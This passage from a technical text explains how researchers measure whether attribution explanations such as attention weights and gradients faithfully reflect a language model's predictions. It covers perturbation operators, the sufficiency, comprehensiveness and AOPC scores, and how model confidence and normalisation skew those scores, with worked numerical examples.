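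The two may still be correlated across inputs, since training shapes the attention heads and the final layer at the same time. Therefore, only experiments on a trained model can show whether confidence is linked to faithfulness for attention explanations.

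## Perturbing the input and scoring faithfulness

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. If a few words drove a prediction, removing them should lower the model's confidence a lot, and keeping only those words should lower it very little. The many scores based on this idea differ in how many words the tester removes, what replaces them and what counts as a large change. These choices can change whether an explanation is judged faithful.

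### Testing one explanation

The model gave the earlier film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a probability of 0.78 for "positive". The tester ranks the words by their attribution scores, and attention puts "gorgeous" and "seductive" first. The tester then chooses how many of the top words to include in the rationale. A common choice is the top 20% of tokens, which would be one word here, but Basu and Chakraborty use both words in their worked example.

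The tester then needs a way to take words out, known as a perturbation operator, the simplest of which is deletion. Keeping only the rationale leaves "gorgeous, seductive", and removing it leaves "a witty movie". The tester runs the model on both texts and records the probability of "positive", the class the model originally predicted, even if the model now predicts the other class.

The two standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Write p for the probability of the originally predicted class, x for the full text and r for the rationale:

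comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, the two words alone get a probability of 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06. They give no probability for "a witty movie", but if it were 0.60, comprehensiveness would be 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18.

A rationale counts as faithful if its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low. Despite its name, the sufficiency score falls as the rationale becomes more sufficient. Both scores can be negative. Negative sufficiency means the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text, perhaps because the rest of the text contained some evidence for another class.

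Both scores depend on the text as well as the explanation. If every line of a long review contains praise, even a perfect ranking gets a low comprehensiveness score, and almost any few sentences get a good sufficiency score.

### Several lengths, curves and flips

DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over several rationale lengths, so that the result doesn't hang on one cutoff. They call the average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With B lengths, and rₖ for the rationale of the k-th length,

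AOPC = (1 / (B + 1)) Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without rₖ)], for k = 0 to B.

*ERASER* uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Its formula also counts a term for k = 0, which is always zero because no tokens are removed, so the sum of five drops is divided by six. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average over four lengths and have no zero term, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those in *ERASER*.

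The average is a weaker safeguard on short texts. If fractions round up to whole tokens, a five-word review has the same one-word rationale at 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, so four of the five drops come from the top word alone.

A deletion curve removes the tokens step by step in ranked order and plots the probability after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and puts the tokens back, highest-ranked first. The summary number is the area under the curve, or roughly its average height. Writing Sₖ for the tokens in the first k of L steps,

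deletion = (1 / (L + 1)) Σₖ p(x without Sₖ)

insertion = (1 / (L + 1)) Σₖ p(Sₖ alone)

A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so low deletion scores and high insertion scores count as faithful. When AOPC and the deletion score use the same steps, AOPC equals p(x) minus the deletion score. If the review's probability goes 0.78, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 as its five words are removed, the deletion score is 0.61 and AOPC is 0.17.

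A decision flip is a change in the predicted class. Some testers count how many tokens they must remove before the class changes, as Serrano and Smith did with attention weights. Others remove a fixed number of tokens from every input and report how often the class changes. In the made-up curve above, the probability never drops below 0.5, so the class never flips, even though the ranking may be excellent. The tester then needs a rule for inputs without a flip.

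These scores use only the order of the tokens. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed one that also uses the sizes of the attribution scores. If φ is the list of scores, f is the model's output and I is a random change to the input, then

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The product I · φ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the other term is the change that actually happens. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so lower is better. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change comprehensiveness but makes infidelity much worse. This sensitivity to scale is a problem for attention explanations, because attention weights always sum to 1 and there is no reason for them to match the size of the output changes. A related score, faithfulness correlation, avoids the problem by measuring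 only whether larger predicted changes go with larger actual ones.

The tester also has to choose the distribution of the perturbation I, and this choice can favour one method. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the perturbation changes one input number at a time by a tiny amount, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the plain gradient. If the perturbation is a single jump from the input to a fixed baseline, the explanations with the lowest infidelity are those that satisfy completeness, such as integrated gradients.

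### Comparing the rationale with random words

A comprehensiveness of 0.18 is hard to interpret by itself, because removing *any* two words out of five might lower the probability by that much. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also reported scores for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On long film reviews, attention had a sufficiency of 0.10, much better than the 0.33 for random rankings, since lower is better. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored 0.58 and random rankings 0.49, so the words ranked highest by attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did.

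Basu and Chakraborty write that *ERASER* has no random baselines, which isn't quite right. What it lacks is a comparison for each separate explanation and a way to tell whether a difference could be luck. Their own test, ICE, adds both. For each input it draws M random sets of tokens, each as large as the rationale, and applies the same operator to all of them. M is 50 for large language models. It then compares how much of the prediction each set preserves when the rest of the text is gone. Let R be the score of the rationale and Rᵢ the score of the i-th random set:

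- Win rate: the share of random sets with Rᵢ < R.
- Effect size: (R − the mean of the Rᵢ) / (the standard deviation of the Rᵢ).
- p-value: (1 + the number of random sets with Rᵢ ≥ R) / (M + 1).

ICE first rescales the scores using the model's output on the full text and on an empty one. For a given input and operator, this can't change which set scores higher, as long as the full text scores higher than the empty one. ICE never removes the rationale while keeping the rest of the text, so its win rate measures a form of sufficiency, not comprehensiveness.

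In Basu and Chakraborty's example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of 50 random sets under deletion, a win rate of 92%, which they describe as strong faithfulness. The p-value is (1 + 4) / 51, or about 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 50 random sets, a rationale has to beat at least 49 of them to get below the threshold (2 / 51 is about 0.039). Calculating the effect size requires the scores of the random sets, which they don't list. If those sets kept an average probability of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the effect size would be (0.72 − 0.60) / 0.08 = 1.5, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

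The example is also too short for the test to work well. Five words make only ten pairs, and the procedure doesn't exclude the rationale itself, so about five of the 50 draws should be ties, which don't count as wins. A win rate of 92% is therefore about the best any pair could achieve here. Ties also lower the expected win rate of a randomly chosen rationale, to 45% for a pair and 40% for a single word. Basu and Chakraborty call any win rate below 50% anti-faithful, so on very short texts that label can apply to an explanation that is merely random. A text of 18 tokens with a four-token rationale has 3,060 possible sets, so ties are too rare to matter.

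Rationale length still affects the results when rationales are compared with random sets. On German sentiment data, GPT-2's gradient scores had a higher win rate than its attention scores when the rationale was the top 10% of tokens (54.5% against 47.2%), but a lower one when it was the top 50% (42.0% against 66.6%).

An explanation can beat 92% of random sets of words and still score well below the best of a thousand. Hase and colleagues tested a simple search that tries random sets and keeps the one that scores best, limited to about 1,000 runs of the model. They compared it with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the outputs for many perturbed copies of the input. The random search had better sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

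### What each operator does to the text

Testers can remove words in ways other than deletion. The table shows what remains of the film review under each of six operators when the tester keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| Operator | Resulting input |
|---|---|
| Deletion | A two-word text |
| Mask token | Five positions, three of them filled with a special marker for a hidden word |
| Zero vector | Five positions, three of them with embeddings made up of zeros |
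| Attention mask | The original text, but no position can attend to the other three words |
| Marginalisation | Many versions in which another model fills the three gaps, with the predictions combined |
| Retrieval infill | The two words surrounded by pieces of other reviews |

Hase and colleagues compared the first five on BERT and RoBERTa, two models of similar design. They trained ten copies of each on SST-2 and ten on SNLI, the dataset on which e-SNLI is based. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since every operator removed the same tokens, they took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the operator produced stranger inputs. The mask token and the attention mask caused the smallest losses. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens, and marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best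 operator. The marginalisation result is less clear, because words that a language model fills in may be natural and still point to the wrong class.

Mask tokens suit BERT, which learned language by filling in masked words. GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word and never saw such a marker. Basu and Chakraborty ran their test with GPT-2 on 100 reviews from SST-2 and found that the win rate collapsed when they replaced deletion with masking:

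| Operator | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Unknown-word marker | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Padding marker | 13.4% | 21.6% |

They attribute this to degenerate outputs. If the model responds in nearly the same way whatever words remain, many comparisons may end in ties, which would pull the win rate far below 50%. Whatever the cause, the figures undercut their claim that random baselines cancel an operator's artefacts. The rationale and the random sets went through the same masking, yet the attention win rate still changed by 47 points. A random baseline corrects for an operator's average damage but not for damage that depends on which words remain.

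For language models that generate text, Basu and Chakraborty therefore use deletion and retrieval infill. Retrieval infill copies spans from other examples in the dataset and filters out words that give away a label. In their illustration with the film review, the filler includes "slow, familiar", and the win rate of "gorgeous" and "seductive" falls from 92% to 44%. The largest gap in their experiments, almost 44 points, is for Llama 3.2, an open model with three billion parameters, on e-SNLI. Its attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under retrieval infill. The win rate of its gradient scores barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%, so attention scored slightly higher than gradients under deletion but far lower under retrieval infill.

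Most gaps are much smaller. Across 21 combinations of a model and a short-text dataset, attention's win rate was higher with deletion than with infill in two thirds of cases, and the median difference was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, it was higher with infill in most cases. Deleting 80% of a long review badly damages the text, while infill preserves its length.

The problem also occurs with images. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign, malignant) and computed deletion curves for several kinds of heat map. When they painted the removed patches black, every method had an area under the curve between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking had 0.355. When they used an attention mask instead, the random ranking rose to 0.512 and the best two methods had 0.336. The black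 patches apparently ruined the prediction regardless of the order in which they were added, so the test couldn't distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

Attention maps do not refer to a class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient heat maps over all three classes to compare the two fairly. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention (0.407) and attention rollout (0.413). Part of the apparent advantage of gradient explanations may therefore come just from being computed for a specific class.

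### Why strange inputs are a problem

A sentiment model trained on whole sentences has rarely seen anything like "gorgeous seductive", so such a text is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. The standard worry is that the probability may fall because the text is odd rather than because important information was removed.

Hase and colleagues find this argument incomplete. They say that for a given trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because the tester replaced some words and the output changed. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to an input unlike that data depends on things nobody meant to include, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights.

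In their simple case, someone fine-tunes BERT to rate the sentiment of single words, then explains each rating by replacing the word with the mask token. This always compares the rating with the output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the model gives "gorgeous" a probability of 0.95 after each of two training runs, but the mask token happens to get 0.90 after the first and 0.20 after the second. The comprehensiveness of "gorgeous" is then 0.05 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, even though both may have learned exactly the same thing about the word.

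Strange inputs can also make high scores easier to obtain. In Hase and colleagues' experiments on SNLI, the random search found sets of words whose removal lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 87 percentage points. They explain that when a model has not learned how to respond to partial texts, a search can more easily find a subset of words that pushes its confidence close to 0 or 1. A high score for an explanation may then reflect this instability more than the evidence the model normally uses.

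### Remedies and what they cost

Natural replacement text is the least intrusive remedy because the tester does not have to change the model. But the new words can also affect the prediction. If retrieval infill puts "slow" next to "gorgeous", a fall in the probability of "positive" may come from "slow". If some of the borrowed words support the prediction, the score understates the effect of removing the original words. The tester also needs a pool of similar texts that the model can process. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, DeepSeek 7B produced no valid results for Hindi and Chinese because its tokenizer failed on the infilled text.

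Another approach is to train the model on partial texts as well as full ones. In each training batch, Hase and colleagues included a second copy of every example with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, and the same label as the original. This counterfactual training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between operators.

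It also changed the faithfulness scores of existing methods, and not all in the same direction. These are the results on SNLI, in percentage points:

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |

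LIME got worse on both scores, while integrated gradients improved. LIME's lead in sufficiency shrank from 24 points to 6, so much of the original gap came from how BERT handled unfamiliar inputs.

The drawback is that the explanations describe a different model, as with Oh and Noh's retrained final layers, so a hospital checking the system it already uses learns little from them. Retraining might also change a prediction's confidence from 0.99 to 0.90, which matters when comparing confident with unconfident predictions.

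Two related methods keep the original model for the task but measure faithfulness on an altered one. F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025) fine-tunes the model on perturbed inputs and measures faithfulness on the fine-tuned version. Basu and Chakraborty point out that this requires separate fine-tuning for each dataset and access to the model's weights, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. ROAR, an earlier method, removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and retrains the model. It can evaluate large sets of explanations only as a group, so it cannot show whether the heat map for a single prediction is faithful.

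Soft perturbation uses each token's attribution score to set how much of the token to remove. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that ordinary tests treat all the words in a rationale alike, even if one has a score of 0.9 and the next 0.3. Their version leaves every token in place but removes some of the numbers in its embedding. The soft sufficiency test keeps each number with a probability equal to the token's attribution score a, and the soft comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability 1 − a. A word with a score of 0.9 therefore keeps about 90% of its embedding in the first test and about 10% in the second.

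To test whether this helped, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each score rated a real attribution higher than a random one, across four datasets and five attribution methods. With the soft versions, the share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chance is 0.5, so soft comprehensiveness is barely better than chance and soft sufficiency is still worse. The comparison also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. If some of them are anti-faithful, a score that rates the random ones higher is correct.

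*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identified a further flaw in soft scores, in a version for text-generating models. This version randomly keeps or blanks out whole tokens, using each token's attribution score as the probability of keeping it, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. For film reviews and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, attention kept 17 words on average, plain gradients 21 and random scores 80. Random scores then got a better soft sufficiency (0.132, where higher is better in this version) than attention (0.052) or plain gradients (0.087).

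Their correction gives every method the same expected number of words. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1 / m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π, for a text of m words with scores sᵢ.

Suppose four words have scores of 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, an average of about 0.26. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.40. The order is the same, but the test now keeps 1.6 words on average instead of about one. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

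After the correction, random scores came last on average in soft sufficiency for both language models tested. Soft comprehensiveness still gave mixed results, with random scores beating attention on one model and plain gradients on the other. The correction makes the amount of text equal, but the model still receives blanked-out embeddings that don't occur in real text. On SST-2, most methods beat random scores in soft sufficiency only when the test kept at least half of the words, far more than the short rationales people usually look at.

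### When the criteria disagree

Even with a perfect operator, different scores can favour different explanations of the same prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a model that has four input features. The model gives a score of 20 when all four are present. They suggest dividing scores by 20 to turn them into probabilities, so the full input has a probability of 1.00. Removing one feature at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

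The table compares three attributions. The rationale for each is its two highest-scored features. The best value in each of the last three columns is in bold.

| Rationale | Probability with rationale alone | Probability with rationale removed | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | **0** |
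| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | **0.65** | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.070 |

Each of the three attributions is best on one of the three scores. The first has zero infidelity because infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the attribution's values are exactly the four resulting drops. Its rationale is the worst of the three on both other scores. Feature 1 contributes a great deal when the other three features are present, but almost nothing when only feature 2 is. The scores disagree because the model depends on combinations of features, and each score tests different combinations.

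More data or a better average wouldn't settle this, because none of it is measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation means. A highlighted phrase could mean that the model would have been less sure without these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words were enough, which sufficiency tests. A list of numbers could be a prediction of how much the output would change, which infidelity tests. The tester has to decide which meaning to test and justify the choice.

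How people will use an explanation can be a reason to choose one faithfulness test over another. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the model's log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One method that a bank's researchers proposed splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. A notice meant to help people find mistakes therefore needs a different test from one meant to divide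 responsibility among the factors.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the full specification of a test together with its justification. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend something similar for heat maps, whose scores depend on the baseline and perturbations used to compute them. For a faithfulness result, the specification includes the measured output, the rationale length, the operator, the random baseline and the criterion. Basu and Chakraborty add that testers should report results from at least two operators side by side and treat the difference as uncertainty about the method.

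When the criteria disagree, the tester should report each separately, since an average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness would hide the conflict and would not correspond to any claim about the model. The same applies to comparisons between confident and unconfident predictions. If attention looks more faithful for confident predictions by sufficiency under deletion, but not by comprehensiveness or under retrieval infill, the tester should claim the difference only for sufficiency under deletion.

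## Keeping confidence out of the faithfulness score

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure drops in predicted probability, so they depend on the model's confidence as well as on the explanation. A comparison of confident and unconfident predictions has to account for this, or any difference may only reflect the shape of the softmax function.

### The same effect, two scores

Take a two-class model and two inputs, one with a logit margin of 1 (confidence 0.73) and one with a margin of 5 (confidence 0.99). In both cases, the explanation correctly ranks the most important token first, and removing that token lowers the margin by 2. Write σ(m) for the probability that goes with a margin m. Then comprehensiveness is

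σ(1) − σ(−1) = 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 for the 0.73 prediction, and

σ(5) − σ(3) = 0.9933 − 0.9526 = 0.041 for the 0.99 prediction.

The token matters equally to the margin in both inputs, but one score is about eleven times the other.

Temperature scaling illustrates the problem. At T = 2, the margins of the confident input become 2.5 and 1.5, and its comprehensiveness rises from 0.041 to 0.107, while the other input's score falls from 0.462 to 0.245. The token ranking and predicted classes do not change, but the gap between the scores shrinks from elevenfold to a little over twofold.

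### A peak that comes from arithmetic

Let d be the amount by which the margin falls when the tester removes the rationale. Comprehensiveness as a function of the original margin is

C(m) = σ(m) − σ(m − d), with slope C′(m) = σ′(m) − σ′(m − d).

The derivative σ′ is the factor p(1 − p) from the earlier discussion of gradients, which falls off symmetrically on both sides of a zero margin. The slope of C is therefore zero when m and m − d are equally far from zero on opposite sides, which happens at m = d/2. The score there is σ(d/2) − σ(−d/2) = tanh(d/4).

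For d = 2, the score peaks at a margin of 1, so the 0.73 prediction already had the highest score that a fall of 2 can produce.

| Logit margin | Confidence | Comprehensiveness when the margin falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.041 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.002 |

The peak moves with the size of the effect, from a confidence of 0.62 for d = 1 to 0.88 for d = 4. A plot of comprehensiveness against confidence can therefore rise and then fall even if every explanation in the dataset is equally good. A straight line fitted to the same points can slope up or down, depending on which confidence levels are common in the data. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues suggest in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) that a general drop in confidence lowers both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but by this arithmetic that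 holds only below the peak.

Comprehensiveness still rises and then falls with confidence if "equally good" means removing an equal share of the margin, a definition one could prefer because a confident prediction has more margin to lose. If removing the rationale always takes away 60% of the margin, comprehensiveness is 0.13 at a confidence of 0.73, peaks at 0.19 near a confidence of 0.91, and falls to 0.11 at 0.99.

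### Sufficiency

Sufficiency is calculated the same way, with d now the margin lost when the tester keeps only the rationale, but a low score counts as good. If each input loses 2 units of margin, the 0.73 prediction gets a poor score of 0.462 and the 0.99 prediction an excellent 0.041.

High confidence therefore makes the same explanation look worse by comprehensiveness and better by sufficiency. A researcher may see this pattern even when the explanations don't differ. The pattern could also come from a real property of the texts, as with the long review that has praise in every line.

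Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, encountered the problem in networks that estimate the probability that a face image is fake. The better a detector recognised a forgery method, the closer its probabilities were to 1, with a correlation of 0.998. A first analysis with deletion curves then ranked the detector's competence in the opposite order to every other measure.

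### Dividing by the effect of the whole text

The oldest correction compares the effect of the rationale with the effect of the whole text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, developed it after finding odd results on Wikipedia comments labelled as personal attacks or not. Annotators highlighted the attacking words, so they highlighted almost nothing in harmless comments. A RoBERTa model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. An empty rationale for a harmless comment therefore had perfect sufficiency and no comprehensiveness, and these scores reflected the model's default answer more than the rationale.

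Write p(∅) for the probability that the model gives the predicted class when the text is empty. Carton and colleagues call p(x) − p(∅) the null difference and divide by it:

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without r)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (p(x) − p(r alone)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

High values are good for both scores. Carton and colleagues also count negative differences as zero and clip the results to between 0 and 1. Without the clipping, normalised sufficiency simplifies to

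(p(r alone) − p(∅)) / (p(x) − p(∅)).

This is also the formula for normalised score retention, which Basu and Chakraborty use in ICE. In their film-review example, the empty text has a probability of 0.50, so "gorgeous" and "seductive" together score (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The two words preserve 79% of the increase in probability from the empty text to the full text.

The correction sharply lowered the sufficiency of rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments, as Carton and colleagues wanted. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, rationales for refuted claims had looked more comprehensive than those for supported ones, and the correction removed most of that gap. Similar gaps between classes remained on long film reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset, so the model's default answer could not explain those.

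It does much less to keep confidence out of the score. The table shows the results of applying it to the two inputs from the start of this section, assuming that the model outputs a probability of 0.5 for an empty text.

| Score | 0.73 prediction | 0.99 prediction | 0.99 prediction at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.462 | 0.041 | 0.107 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 1 (2.00 before clipping) | 0.083 | 0.251 |

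For every prediction above 0.99, the null difference is between 0.49 and 0.50, so dividing by it roughly doubles the raw score and does not remove the compression near 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 multiplies the confident prediction's normalised score by 3 and its raw score by 2.6.

Normalised sufficiency is least reliable when the model's confidence is close to its confidence on an empty text, because the denominator is then tiny. If p(x) = 0.52 and p(∅) = 0.50, a rationale with a probability of 0.53 has a normalised sufficiency of 1.5, and one with 0.49 has −0.5. A difference of 0.01 in probability therefore moves the score by 0.5, compared with only 0.02 when p(x) = 0.99. Clipping removes the extreme values but turns many of them into zeros and ones, more or less at random. In a balanced two-class task, the predictions affected are mostly the unconfident ones, so that group's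 scores are far noisier than the confident group's.

A confident prediction can have the same problem if the model is also confident about an empty text. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) describe a sentiment model that rated the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with a probability of 0.991. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 0.717. Masking two more words, which left only "words", brought it back to 0.948. If a fully masked text also had a probability of 0.948, the null difference would be 0.043, and the drop from masking the three important words would be more than six times as large. Crothers and colleagues warn that outputs for nearly empty texts are hard to predict and may differ between classes even in a balanced dataset.

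For a single input, dividing by a positive constant cannot change which of two explanations scores higher, though clipping can create ties. Normalising therefore doesn't help a score tell real attributions from random ones. In Zhao and Aletras's tests, the ordinary scores that did worse than chance at this were already normalised in this way.

The formula is also easy to get wrong. In an appendix to *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) print normalised sufficiency with the rationale's sufficiency in the denominator, where Carton and colleagues use the empty text's sufficiency. For the film review, the printed version gives 0.22 / 0.06, or about 3.7, instead of 0.79.

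*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score of a random baseline, so that anything above 1 is better than random. This works well when all the effects are small, because the same factor p(1 − p) appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. It overcorrects when the effects are larger. If removing a random token lowers the margin by 0.5 in both of our inputs, the ratio is 4.3 for the 0.73 prediction and 9.5 for the 0.99 prediction. The explanation of the confident prediction then looks more than twice as faithful, although the two explanations are equally good.

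### Normalized AOPC

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares a score with the best and worst scores any ranking could get for the same model and input. Its version of AOPC removes all the tokens, one at a time, and averages the resulting drops in the model's output. It starts with the highest-ranked token to measure comprehensiveness and with the lowest-ranked to measure sufficiency, for which a low average is good.

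They show the need for limits with two small linear models that have four features each:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

A feature equals 1 when present and 0 after the tester removes it, so both models output 1.0 for the full input. The coefficients are the correct attribution. Removing the features of f₁ from most to least important gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, averaging 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, averaging 0.90. Both explanations are perfect and both outputs are the same, but f₂ scores better because it relies on fewer features.

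Two further models combine features. The model f₃ adds 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present and 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present, while f₄ requires both features of each pair. These are the possible scores for all four models:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f₃ (either feature of a pair) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f₄ (both features of a pair) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

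The worst possible ranking for f₄ gets a higher score than the best possible ranking for f₃. Normalized AOPC puts every model and input on the same scale from 0 to 1:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

(The main formula in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator. This must be a misprint, since the algorithm printed later subtracts the lowest.)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and twelve tokens can be removed in 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one token at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining token and keeps only the B partial orders with the largest total drop so far. A second search keeps those with the smallest. This takes about B × N² runs of the model for N tokens.

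A narrow search can miss the true limit when features work together. With B = 1 on f₃, no single removal lowers the output, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the program removes x₃ first, it removes x₄ next and ends with an AOPC of 0.40, while the true maximum is 0.60. Edin and colleagues found that B = 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG News, a set of short news texts, needed B = 1,000. They suspect that interactions between words explain the difference.

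They tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed which model looked most faithful but rarely changed which method did. For comprehensiveness on AG News, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalising was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for attribution methods. For sufficiency on the longer SST-2 texts, it was 0.43 and 0.92. They list eleven published studies that compare unnormalised scores across models and may need to be re-examined.

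Edin and colleagues consider normalising unnecessary for only ranking methods on one model. Comparing confident with unconfident predictions is different, because the score's limits also vary from input to input.

Normalising the score can leave some of the effect of confidence in place. Suppose the words in a three-word text contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the margin, and the explanation swaps the top two. The ordinary AOPC is 0.30 with a margin of 5 and 0.17 with a margin of 1. The normalised scores are 0.79 and 0.70. Most of the relative gap is gone, but the explanation for the confident prediction still looks slightly better.

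The denominator can again be very small. It is zero if all the words matter equally, and it shrinks as the model's confidence approaches its confidence on an empty text. The calculation is also slow. With B = 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a data-centre graphics chip, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

### Scoring in logits

A more direct remedy is to measure the fall in the log-odds of the predicted class. With two classes, this is the fall in the logit margin, so both of our inputs score 2. At T = 2 both score 1, and comparisons between inputs to the same model don't change. With more classes, the log-odds is again safer than the raw logit, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect it.

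Because the log-odds has no upper limit, an average over a dataset can depend mostly on a handful of extremely confident predictions. A fall in probability from 0.999999 to 0.9999 lowers the log-odds by 4.6, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers it by only 0.8, but few users would call the first change more important.

A confident prediction also has more log-odds to lose. If the rationale always accounts for 60% of the margin, the score is 0.6 at a margin of 1 and 3 at a margin of 5, so it now rises with confidence. Dividing by the total fall between the full text and an empty one gives 60% in both cases, regardless of temperature, but the denominator can again be small. No formula can settle whether to use the amount or the share, because that depends on what "equally faithful" means.

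Log-odds scores also need precise probabilities, which companies don't always supply. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options described in text and is available only through an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals. None of the methods they tested gave calibrated intervals for the effect of a word under this rounding. The two inputs from the start show why. When the rounded probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, the true fall in log-odds is between 1.9 and 2.1, but when it falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the true fall could be anything from 1.1 to 2.4. A probability above 0.995 rounds to 1.00, which has infinite log-odds.

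### Using only the order

Some scores avoid these problems by ignoring the size of the change. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) bases both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a count of decision flips. Temperature has no effect on this count, whatever the number of classes. The margin still affects it, because removing the top token flips the 0.73 prediction but not the 0.99 prediction. The count can also depend more on the model than on the explanation. Crothers and colleagues compared a BERT and a RoBERTa model that were about equally good at spotting toxic Wikipedia comments. They masked the words in each comment in order of importance. The predicted class never changed for 9% of the comments with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa.

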